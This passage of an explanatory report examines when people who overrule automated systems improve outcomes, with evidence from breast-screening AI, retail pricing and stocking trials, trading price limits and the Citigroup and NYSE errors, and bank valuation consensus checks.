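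The follow-up included 371 cancers that the original screening had not found. Some were interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, and others were found at the next round three years later. Warren and colleagues' percentages imply that at least one reader in the AI pairing had flagged 124 of these women, compared with 51 for the two human readers. After the panel's arbitration, 31 women remained flagged in the AI pairing and 21 in the human pairing, so most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early was lost.

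In all, the panels overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 appeared at the next round. In Google's own account of the research, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) call these dismissals mistakes and recommend more work on building experts' trust and explaining the AI's results.

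But the AI had not correctly located all 93 cancers. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the women, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. It had marked the cancer and nothing else in only 24. A recall based on a misplaced box might still have found the cancer, but the panel had no good reason to be persuaded by that box.

Distrust of AI may not explain many of these dismissals either. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in which the AI read first and a radiologist second. The radiologists dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had flagged, seven when they knew the first reader was an AI and six when they did not. Most were small masses or subtle asymmetries. Thirteen cases are too few to detect a modest bias, but the results suggest that the images themselves were unconvincing.

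#### What later cancers can't show

A cancer that appears two years after a mammogram may not have been visible on it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found no abnormality in 82 of the mammograms (69%). A panel that dismissed one of those 82 may therefore have read the image correctly, even though the woman turned out to have cancer.

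Follow-up can also be too short. If a slow tumor takes five years to cause symptoms and is too faint to see at the next screening, a study with 39 months of follow-up will record the AI's correct flag as a false alarm. In Aberdeen, the three-year follow-up was not yet available when de Vries and colleagues published, so nobody knew how many of the 1,290 dismissed women had cancer. The main outcome in ScreenTrustCAD was cancer detected within three months of the mammogram (Physician's Weekly, 2023).

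Some slow-growing tumors would never have harmed the woman, and finding them early exposes her to treatment without any benefit. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found in the German unit were luminal A-like, a type that tends to grow slowly. Of the 13 cancers that the AI missed, four were triple-negative, a more aggressive type. An AI with this pattern scores better when every cancer counts equally than when cancers are weighted by how dangerous they are.

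#### The MASAI trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, the largest randomized trial of AI in breast screening. The Swedish trial assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, and its main outcome was interval cancers. The AI's estimate of each woman's risk determined whether one or two radiologists read her mammogram. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

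The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the interval cancer rate with AI support was no worse than with ordinary double reading, within the margin the trial allowed. Screening caught a larger share of cancers in the AI-supported group than the 73.8% it caught with double reading. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, according to epocrates.

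MASAI is better evidence than the other studies that AI can improve a whole screening program, because the researchers randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI and tracked later cancers. It provides much less evidence about whether panels should overrule an AI. The radiologists used the software as an aid, so the result combines the effects of the AI's sorting, its marks and the radiologists' reactions to them.

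### Why panels dismiss so many flags

Few women who attend screening have cancer, so even a good AI produces mostly false alarms. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* covers 129,385 examinations at a Norwegian hospital, with 947 cancers found at screening or between rounds. An AI that flagged the riskiest 5% would flag about 6,470 examinations, and at least 85% of those would be false alarms even if it caught every cancer.

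In Warren and colleagues' study, the AI recommended recalling 3,124 women who had no cancer, and the panels overruled it for 2,307 of them. The panels also overruled it for 93 women who were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, or 3.9% of the 2,400 AI flags they dismissed. They therefore spared about 25 women without cancer a recall for each woman with cancer they did not recall.

Whether that is a good trade depends partly on the yield the program accepts from its human readers. The Stockholm meeting recalled women flagged by one radiologist even though only 3.4% of those recalls found cancer. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since many of the London cancers could not have been found at the time. Still, a program that accepts such a low yield from its radiologists should not demand a much higher one from its AI.

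Panels also have information that the AI lacks. Google's system used only the current mammogram, while the panels could also see the one from the previous round. A lump that has looked the same for three years is less likely to be cancer than a new one. In Aberdeen, 54% of dismissals were made because nothing notable had changed since the last mammogram, and another 30% because the marked area had benign features.

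Earlier images are useful, but they can mislead the panel about a slow-growing cancer. They were available for 75% of the women with cancer whose AI flags the London panels dismissed, compared with 51% of all the cases arbitrated with the AI. In about two-thirds of the dismissed cases with earlier images, the readers said those images had changed their decision. Warren and colleagues suggest that the panels may have seen no change and concluded that the AI was wrong. They recommend building earlier images into the model, which would let its developers estimate from past outcomes how reassuring a lack of change should be.

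The readers' inexperience with AI may also have mattered. Only one of the 22 had used AI before the study, although all of them trained on 100 cases with known outcomes. Radiologists can overrule an AI much less often as they gain experience with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists using an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change, so it is unclear whether they had learned when to trust the AI or had just become less willing to overrule it.

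### Treating the AI as a separate witness

In *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) tested how radiologists combine an AI's opinion with their own. They asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, and varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, according to the summary of the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper on how people respond to AI advice.

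Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement, which economists call automation neglect. They also treated the prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist notices a shadow that multiplies the odds by 4, and the AI's prediction alone would also multiply them by 4. If the AI picked up something else, the combined odds are 16 to 9, a 64% chance. If it only reacted to the same shadow, its prediction adds nothing, and the chance is 31%. A radiologist who assumes the evidence is separate but multiplies the odds by only 2 for the AI's prediction gets 47%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

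The two mistakes can therefore partly cancel out when the radiologist and the AI agree. When they disagree, radiologists who underweight the AI stay too close to their own first opinion. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would fix only one of the mistakes, and could make them overconfident when they and the AI have reacted to the same shadow.

The radiologists at the Stockholm meeting may have made a similar mistake when they gave so much weight to a second radiologist's agreement. But the experiment studied individual radiologists reading chest X-rays, so it can't show that radiologists reason the same way in consensus meetings.

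A different kind of scan can provide evidence that neither the AI nor the panel has. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial of women whose mammograms had been read as negative but whom an AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had an additional MRI. In such a program, when the AI disagrees with the radiologists, the woman is offered another test, so nobody has to decide from the mammogram alone which was right.

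## Managers who overrule pricing and stocking software

A retailer can accept its managers' overrides for some products and block them for others, chosen at random, and then compare the profits. Few of the medical studies had such a comparison, so they could rarely show what would have happened without the override.

The managers in these experiments mostly relied on what they knew about products, suppliers and customers, not on a formal reference signal such as a market price. The trials therefore measure the effect of discretion but can't show how much weight a particular outside estimate deserves.

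Companies have good reason to keep people involved, since unsupervised pricing software can fail as badly as the two booksellers' did. But managers don't necessarily improve ordinary decisions.

### Keeping car parts that the software flagged

An American car-parts retailer built a tool that forecast demand for each part in each store and flagged poor sellers for removal. The company's merchants, who choose what the stores stock, could override the tool and keep a flagged part on the shelves. They did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*

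Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested these overrides in a 12-month trial. The merchants made their decisions as usual. For each part, the retailer then followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the other 85%. The trial compared stores that carried out a merchant's decision with stores that did not carry out that same decision.

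The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they increased it by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market. The net effect was negative because the great majority of parts were mature or declining.

A new part has no sales history for the tool to learn from, but the merchants could learn about demand from their suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its dealer usually handles repairs and buys the parts from their manufacturers. Those manufacturers also supply the retailer, so they know how a new part is selling before the retailer does. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers discuss this constantly. A supplier probably has much less to add about a part with years of sales history.

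### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

Merchants can also use their knowledge earlier, by correcting the demand forecast and leaving the stocking decision to the software. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) tested this at a spare-parts chain with 24 merchants and 17,476 parts. Letting merchants adjust the forecasts raised profit by 4.92% compared with full automation.

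An adjustment adds some error, so it improves a forecast only if it removes more error than it adds. In the trial, the merchants' adjustments added 2,361 to the average squared error and removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770. The regression described earlier gives a best weight of about 0.87 on the merchants' forecast. Replacing the software's forecast with theirs was therefore better than leaving it alone, but moving it about 87% of the way would have been better still.

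Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came from a small group of 521 new parts, for which the adjustments cut the average squared error from 5.98 to 2.35 on the study's scale. For established parts, the adjustments left the error almost unchanged, at about 2.25.

The profit gain was concentrated too. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the parts by how much margin each had earned the previous year. The top tenth accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain, while adjustments reduced profit for some parts in the lower half. By these estimates, the chain would have earned slightly more if it had allowed adjustments only for the top 30% of parts. That cutoff comes from the same data as the estimates, so it would need to be tested on new data.

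The two trials involved different tasks, and neither directly compared overriding forecasts with overriding decisions. In the 2020 trial, merchants could only keep a part that the tool had flagged, while in the 2025 trial they could move a forecast up or down by any amount. The trials therefore don't establish that people should correct forecasts and leave decisions alone.

People may also be more willing to accept an algorithm's output if it uses their forecasts. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi found that workers at a drinks vending-machine business were reluctant to take an algorithm's advice, but became more willing once it included their forecasts.

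### Discounts at Zalando

Software sets most prices at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Each week it forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts, then chooses the discount with the highest forecast profit. Built-in limits prevent sudden price changes. A category manager, who may cover a range as narrow as men's outdoor sportswear, can then replace the software's discount with a deeper one. These overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

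*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando blocked managers from overriding the software's prices for randomly chosen groups of similar products. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando. The researchers ranked overrides using the company's predictions of the profit margin at the manager's price and at the software's price.

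To limit the risk, the first experiment covered only the lower-ranked half of overrides. It lasted 15 days and included 32,897 products in 12 countries. The category managers didn't know about it, so they couldn't change their behavior in response. The second experiment lasted 13 days in eight countries and covered the whole range, about 650,000 products. The table shows what happened to the products whose prices managers had tried to change.

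| Overrides blocked | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, lower-ranked half | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, lower-ranked half | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, higher-ranked half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The managers' better discounts were clearly worthwhile, since profit on those products fell by about a third without them. The evidence against their worse discounts is less consistent. The 237% figure is so large partly because the starting profit was small. At the managers' prices, one half of the products in the first experiment made money overall and the other half lost money.

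In the second experiment, blocking the lower-ranked half raised profit by only 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about −9% to 30%, so the effect could have been zero. Huelden and colleagues think the sample was probably too small to detect it, but the upper end of the interval is too low for that to fully explain the difference from the first experiment. The overrides also seem to have been milder, since blocking them raised prices by about 14%, compared with roughly a third in the first experiment.

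Huelden and colleagues' main explanation for the harmful overrides is that category managers chose one discount for all countries. Suppose the software discounts a coat by 10% in Sweden, where it is selling well, and by 30% in Spain, where it is not. A manager who sets 40% everywhere may be about right for Spain but discounts too much in Sweden. Discounts varied more between countries when Zalando blocked the overrides, which confirms that managers made them more uniform but doesn't prove that uniformity caused the losses.

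The useful overrides may have worked because managers could go beyond the software's limits. A cap on weekly price changes keeps the software from acting on a bad forecast, but it also blocks large discounts that would have been profitable. If a manager who knows the fashion market proposes a large discount and the company's forecast supports it, the case for exceeding the cap is stronger.

Zalando could use the same ranking to decide which overrides to accept. However, the ranking relies on the company's forecasts, so using it may lead Zalando to reject an override from a manager who has noticed a new trend the forecasts miss.

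### Why Zara's managers cut prices

At the fashion chain Zara, software recommended clearance prices that would maximize revenue to country managers, who each set prices for all the stores in a country. The managers' pay also rose with revenue, and a 2008 pilot in two countries had increased clearance revenue by 5.8%. But Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers often ignored the recommendations in seven clearance sales between 2010 and 2013. In the winter 2010 sale, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61% of recommendations, while managers working for franchise companies followed 46%.

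Managers often cut prices that the software recommended keeping. Across all the software's recommendations in that sale, the median was no change, but the managers' median decision was a cut of about 20%.

Before Zara introduced the software, managers usually marked down products that weren't selling fast enough to run out before the sale ended. They seem to have kept doing so afterwards. Each extra week the stock would take to run out made an override about one percentage point more likely.

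A store can earn less by selling all its stock. If it can sell 80 of its 100 coats at €50 or all 100 at €35, the higher price brings in €4,000 and the lower one €3,500. But a manager can see the 20 unsold coats more easily than the €500 the store would lose by charging the lower price.

Managers also used to merge price groups so they had fewer prices to set. When there were more groups to price, managers of Zara's own stores overrode the software more often, which suggests they were still trying to simplify the job. Franchise managers overrode it slightly less often, perhaps because they were glad to hand over the extra work.

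#### Two changes to the screen

In 2011 Zara began showing managers how much revenue they had earned so far, as a percentage of what the initial stock would have brought in at full price. This had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the software.

In 2012 Zara also began showing managers their own figure for the same week and product group a year earlier. Franchise managers then followed about 9.5 percentage points more of the recommendations, relative to managers of Zara's own stores. A manager may not know whether 38% is good, but can interpret it easily if last year's figure was 33%.

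This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial. Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, and the managers used for comparison had helped design it. The study measured how often managers followed the software, not how much each override gained or lost. Revenue improved over the same period, but other things could have contributed.

### Which way managers err

Managers at a Chinese pharmacy chain made the opposite mistake from those at Zara. In the field experiment in *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, the chain let them change some prices. They only started doing so after two months, and they tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. Sales and revenue fell significantly, even though the managers received a share of their store's revenue.

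A manager who raises a price can see at once how much more each sale earns but has to guess how many customers will go elsewhere. In Gies College of Business' *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue* (2024), Iris Wang, one of the researchers, suggests labeling products whose buyers are especially sensitive to price. Experienced managers caused no significant losses, perhaps because they better understood how customers would react.

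The direction of a change also matters in demand forecasting. Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in *Forecast value added in demand planning*. People's adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse.

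But downward changes aren't always safer. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of a car-parts retailer whose managers could override stocking recommendations for company-owned and independent stores. Only 7% of their overrides for company-owned stores reduced stock. For independent stores, the figure was 37%, because the owners wanted to tie up less cash. These reductions often removed parts that probably would have sold.

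The same managers overrode 48% of all recommendations for one product category. The researchers judged that about four in five of these overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. The study was observational, so it gives weaker evidence than the trials do of what would have happened without the overrides.

### Allowing only a few overrides

A company can limit how many outputs its staff may change. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested such limits with 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company whose software decided how much of each product to restock. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of three conditions: no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two downward overrides per machine.

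Workers with unlimited overrides reduced inventory by 1.95%, but sales also fell by 1.19%. Workers limited to two overrides reduced inventory by 1.28% without hurting sales. They chose better products to override, presumably because they had to save their overrides for the clearest cases. Experienced workers did best with the limit, and new products again benefited more than most.

This evidence is unusually useful for designing an override policy because it compares a limited right to override with both a ban and complete freedom. The limit also requires no new software or training. But a limit of two may be wrong elsewhere, particularly if a software fault affects dozens of products at once.

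### What short trials leave out

Zalando's first experiment lasted two weeks, which is a short time to judge a discount. Blocking the managers' discounts reduced the number of items sold by 65%, which left the company with more stock. If Zalando later had to clear that stock at very low prices, the blocked discounts may have been better than they looked. The car-parts trial lasted a year, so this problem was much less likely to affect it.

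Zalando has since built pricing software for sales events that accounts for what unsold stock could earn later. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) reports that profit was about 6% higher in 23 tests than with the previous mixture of software and manual pricing. The company changed its forecasts and its pricing method at the same time, so the gain can't be attributed to fewer overrides. People still oversee the prices and choose how much long-term profit to give up for more revenue now.

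The trials also measure overrides almost entirely by commercial results, mainly profit. A driver who can't find a part may never return to the store, and a profit figure for that part would not include the lost future purchases. The results may not apply to other companies, because the trials cover only a few retailers and the value of an override depends on how good the software is and what the managers know.

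A permanent policy could also change how managers work. Zalando's category managers kept looking for products to discount because they didn't know the company was blocking some of their changes. If they learned it would reject half their proposals, they might choose more carefully, or they might stop watching the market so closely.

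## Reference prices in automated trading and valuation

Unlike a car-parts merchant who doubts a demand forecast, a trading firm usually has a market price for comparison, because someone has bought or sold the same share within the last few seconds. Trading systems therefore compare orders with recent prices, and when the gap is too large they hold the order instead of correcting it.

Suppose a fund's algorithm sends an order to sell a share at $50 when the share last traded at $100. The software may be faulty, or it may have reacted to bad news before anyone else. Moving the order to $75, halfway to the market price, would be wrong in both cases. If the software is faulty, the fund doesn't want to sell at $75 either, and if the news is bad, the fund may find no buyer at that price.

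Blending would also make the reference price less accurate, because market prices come from the same orders that the exchange would be correcting. If an exchange moved every order halfway to the last price, a share whose value had dropped from $100 to $50 would trade at $75, then $62.50, then $56.25, and the early buyers would overpay.

### Price limits and cancelled trades

The first limits apply before an order leaves the trading firm. A soft block is a warning that the trader can override, while a hard block stops the order outright. Some blocks compare the order's price with a recent market price. Others limit its dollar value, or its size relative to normal daily trading volume. Firms need both price checks and limits on value or size, because an order for a thousand times too many shares can still have a normal price.

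US exchanges apply a second check, called "limit up-limit down" (LULD), to orders from every firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved it as a pilot in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. Under the rules on the LULD Plan's website, the reference price is the average price of a stock's trades over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, a stock in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 index that costs more than $3 can trade up to 5% above or below that reference. For most other stocks above $3, the limit is 10%.

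For example, if a large company's shares have averaged $40 over the past five minutes, they can trade between $38 and $42. Suppose bad news then drops the price to a steady $38.50. The reference changes only when the new average differs from the old one by at least 1%, so it stays at $40 for about 80 seconds, until the average falls to $39.60. The band then moves to between $37.62 and $41.58.

In a faster fall, the lowest price that any seller is asking may drop to the bottom of the band. Traders then have 15 seconds to clear the orders there. If they don't, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and it can extend the pause for another five. The pauses are meant to accommodate "more fundamental price moves", according to a regulatory notice reproduced by Justia (2024). A pause gives other traders time to notice if a typing error caused the fall, and if real news caused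 it, the price can settle at its new level afterwards.

Exchanges can also cancel a trade afterwards if its price was clearly erroneous. Galik (2024), in *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*, explains that for stocks above $50 the usual threshold for cancelling is 3% from a reference price. But exchanges generally can't cancel a trade that took place inside a published limit up-limit down band, so traders know at once that such a trade will stand. If the band is wrong, however, the exchange has given up its main way of correcting the result.

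### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms in Britain, the order screen had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created an order to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

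The trader did check the size of the order, using a field that multiplied the number of units by the index's last closing price, which came from an outside data feed. The feed was down that morning, and the software used −1 in place of the missing price. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000. This seemed to confirm the figure the trader expected, but it was only the number of units the trader had entered, multiplied by −1. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

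At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's bank safety regulator, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them. One of those warnings should have compared the order's total value with a $100 million limit, but because of the missing data it showed only a message that the total could not be found.

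A last box gave the value of what remained, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the order | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading algorithm rejects part of it | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend part of it during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspends the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

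The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the whole day, which limited the damage. It began selling at 8:56:40, and within five minutes an index of European shares outside Britain was more than 4% below its previous close. At 9:07 the trader checked a separate system showing the desk's overall risk. It should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order screen, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

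Nobody else at the bank caught the error in those 14 minutes. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team, whose system filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email at 9:31, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

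Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA thought the failures were worse because it and the bank's own compliance staff had repeatedly criticized the bank's trading controls.

Better warnings might have helped, since a list of 711 is about as easy to ignore as the drug alerts that doctors dismiss. But a hard limit would have worked even if nobody read the warnings. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and in 2022 that limit cancelled any basket of shares worth more than $4 billion. London had no such limit until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the error.

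Another control did use a market price, suspending sales of a stock once its price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. The arrival price is a good reference because an order's own sales can't lower it. But staff had raised the percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the change afterwards. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders. Citigroup returned the threshold to 5% four days later.

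### When the price bands failed

On 3 June 2024 the reference itself was wrong. The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA), which publishes the price bands for stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), reported a problem with the bands between 9:30, when the market opened, and 10:27. In a statement quoted by The Stack (2024), the CTA said new software it had installed might have caused the problem. Trading paused in up to 40 stocks, according to the NYSE statement in Fox Business' *NYSE technical trading glitch hits Berkshire Hathaway, others* (2024).

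BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that at about 9:50, roughly a dozen trades in Berkshire Hathaway's A shares went through at $185.10. The shares had closed at $627,400 the previous trading day, so the company appeared to have lost 99.97% of its value.

Anyone who doubted that price could have checked it against Berkshire's B shares. An A share can be exchanged for 1,500 B shares, and the B shares were down only 1.1%, according to Sharecast's *NYSE technical glitch prompts trading halt on Berkshire Hathaway shares* (2024).

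The faulty bands can explain why trading stopped in healthy stocks, and perhaps why nothing blocked a price as low as $185. But they don't fully explain the trades at that price, because anyone selling a share should get the highest available bid first. The trader Joe Saluzzi made this objection the same day, in a post that Markets Media (2024) reproduced.

NYSE reacted quickly at first, halting the A shares and announcing at 9:52 that it was investigating. The CTA fixed the bands at 10:27 by switching to its backup data center, which still ran the previous version of the software. If the CTA had updated both centers at once, the backup would probably have had the same fault.

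#### The second error

Correcting the false trades took much longer. During the halt, the last price on the public record was still about $185, and many small investors placed orders to buy at whatever price the market offered. Galik, the chief executive of Interactive Brokers, thinks they expected to pay about $185 and that many would have withdrawn their orders if NYSE had cancelled the false trades first. His firm had asked for later trades to be cancelled too, so it had an interest in blaming the exchange, but his argument is plausible.

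Trading resumed at 11:35:54 at $648,000, about 4% above the price before the fault, although there had been no news about the company. In the next 98 seconds the price rose to $741,971. It then dropped by more than $100,000 within seconds, and the shares ended the day at $631,110.

Berkshire's A shares had a 10% band, so with a reference of $648,000 they could not have traded above $712,800. The reference must have risen to at least $674,500 to allow the peak price. Just after a halt, the reference averages only the few trades since the reopening, so it rises if buyers are pushing the price up.

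NYSE cancelled the trades at or below $603,718.30, according to Fortune (2024). That is exactly 3% below $622,390, so the exchange seems to have applied its usual limit to a price from just before the fault. Galik says NYSE cancelled them shortly before 4 p.m. Fortune puts the announcement at 9 p.m., which would match if that is London time.

The trades between $648,000 and $742,000 stood because they were inside the bands. Under the older rule, the exchanges could have cancelled at least some of them for being more than 3% from the price before the fault. Galik estimates that investors, brokers and NYSE together lost tens of millions of dollars.

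Galik proposed that after a technical fault the reference should include the last orderly price before the halt, with a large weight that shrinks to zero over five to ten minutes. He also wanted a narrower band for very expensive shares, no more than $25,000 above or below the reference. With equal weights on $622,000 and $648,000, the reference at the reopening would have been $635,000 and the highest permitted price $660,000. Using the old price would be a bad rule after real news, when it is out of date. Galik sensibly limited the rule to halts caused by an exchange's own systems.

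### Managers who overrule a trading strategy

The limits above stop individual orders. An investment manager may also overrule a whole strategy, for example by refusing to buy a stock the model picked. There is little good evidence about whether this helps.

*Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market* (Greenblatt, 2012) provides the most direct comparison. Greenblatt's firm ranked US stocks with a published formula and offered clients two kinds of account. In one, the firm bought top-ranked stocks on a fixed schedule. In the other, clients chose from the same list and decided when to trade. Over two years, the automatic accounts returned 84.1% and the self-managed ones 59.4%, while the S&P 500 returned 62.7%.

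Greenblatt noticed that clients avoided companies with well-known problems, though many of those companies later did best. Clients also sold after losses and bought after gains. The best-performing self-managed account belonged to someone who bought stocks from the list at the start and did nothing for two years.

This is weak evidence against overrides. Clients chose their own type of account, the figures come from a firm that sells the automatic version, and the clients were not professional managers. Part of the gap may also come from holding cash rather than from choosing stocks, since many self-managed clients held more cash while the market was rising fast. A client who put 70% in the automatic strategy and kept 30% in cash would have made 58.9%, almost exactly the self-managed return.

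Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017), in *Man vs. Machine*, compared hedge funds that follow systematic rules with funds whose managers use their own judgement. Their sample covered 9,137 funds from 1996 to 2014, according to LeCompte, in *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?* Among funds that bet on broad economic trends, the systematic ones earned 4.9% a year after fees and after adjusting for risk, while the discretionary ones earned 1.6%. Among funds that invest in shares, the systematic ones earned 1.1% and the discretionary ones 1.2%. Three of the four researchers worked for or advised Man Group, which runs systematic funds. More importantly, the study does not test the effect of overriding a model, because it compares different funds, and the discretionary managers may not have had a model to override.

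Judgement may be more useful when the meaning of a model's data changes. Dyer, Guest and Yu (2021) found that when new accounting standards redefined important figures in company accounts, mutual funds that invested by quantitative rules temporarily did worse than funds that relied on people. Suppose a new standard makes companies report their leases as debt. A model trained on older accounts may classify an airline as having borrowed heavily, while an analyst knows that only the reporting has changed. The car-parts merchants had a similar advantage with new products.

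An employee of Two Sigma, an investment firm that relies on quantitative models, made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen of them. The SEC found that staff had recognized weaknesses in certain models by March 2019 but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. The firm repaid $165 million to clients and agreed to a $90 million penalty. Prosecutors charged the employee with fraud and money laundering in September 2025, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025), and allege that he made further changes to hide the earlier ones. The case shows why a firm should record every change to its models and who made it, though it provides no evidence about honest overrides.

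With such a record, a fund could calculate what its strategy would have earned without the manager's changes. Comparing annual returns would be a slow way to tell whether the changes helped. If they added one percentage point a year on average, with a standard deviation of four points, the fund would need 64 years of results before the average gain was twice its standard error. Scoring each override separately would give an answer sooner if the manager makes many of them and they don't all depend on the same bet.

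### Checking a model's price against other banks

Banks also need prices for contracts that hardly ever trade. A bank might hold an option that pays out if the S&P 500 is 50% higher in five years. If nobody has traded the same option for weeks, the bank calculates its value with a pricing model. *Valuation Uncertainty and Disagreement in OTC Derivatives Markets* (Danielsson, Ergun and colleagues, 2015) explains that banks adjust such models to match the prices of contracts that do trade, then use them to value those that don't.

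Because the trader who holds the option benefits from a high value, a separate valuation-control team checks the model's price. The team often compares it with a consensus price from Totem, a service that collects valuations from about 120 participants, mainly banks. S&P Global (2025), which owns Totem, describes the service as a way to verify prices independently.

Totem usually runs once a month. Each bank sends its best estimates of the current market prices of a standard list of contracts, without seeing the other banks' estimates. Totem rejects estimates it considers poor, removes the highest and lowest of the rest, and averages what is left. Suppose seven banks value an option at $96, $99, $100, $101, $102, $104 and $118. Without the $96 and the $118, the average is $101.20. The bank that sent $118 learns within hours that its estimate is far from the others, though it never sees their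 individual figures.

The gap between the bank's valuation and the consensus is a good reason to look for a mistake in the bank's model. But the consensus is a peer benchmark, and if most banks use the same formula and adjust it to the same traded options, their errors will be correlated. The eventual payout is almost no evidence of whether today's value was right, because what a five-year option pays depends mostly on what the market does before it expires. A real trade in the same contract would be a better check, but the bank needs the consensus because such trades are rare.

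#### Do the banks copy each other?

Copying would make the consensus slow to adjust and falsely reassuring. Suppose an option's value drops from $100 to $80 and every bank estimates this correctly. If each bank submits the average of its own estimate and last month's consensus, the new consensus is $90, then $85 a month later, then $82.50. Each month the banks agree on a value that is too high.

*Strategic Uncertainty in Financial Markets* (Ergun and Uthemann, 2022) estimates how much weight banks put on the consensus. It uses every bank's anonymized submissions for S&P 500 options from December 2002 to February 2015. The paper fits a statistical model to these data in which a bank updates its estimate using its private information and the previous consensus.

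The banks made little use of the consensus when valuing options. For one-year options with terms close to the current level of the index, which also trade on exchanges, they relied almost entirely on their own information. They gave the consensus more weight for options with extreme terms, but even then it reduced their uncertainty about the value by at most 4%.

Banks that were above the consensus one month also tended to be above it the next. If a fifth of a bank's gap from the consensus disappeared each month, for example, half of it would remain after about three months. Such lasting disagreement is hard to explain if banks simply copy the consensus. It lasts partly because banks stick to their own earlier estimates. For one-year options that pay out only if the index rises by more than 50%, banks put about half the weight on what they had believed the month before.

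The consensus was more useful for learning what competitors thought. Without it, the banks' uncertainty about one another's valuations would have been up to 37% higher. This matters because a bank that buys an option from a client usually wants to make an offsetting trade with another bank. If every other bank values the option at $101, the bank can't sell it for $118 today, even if it is sure the option is worth that much.

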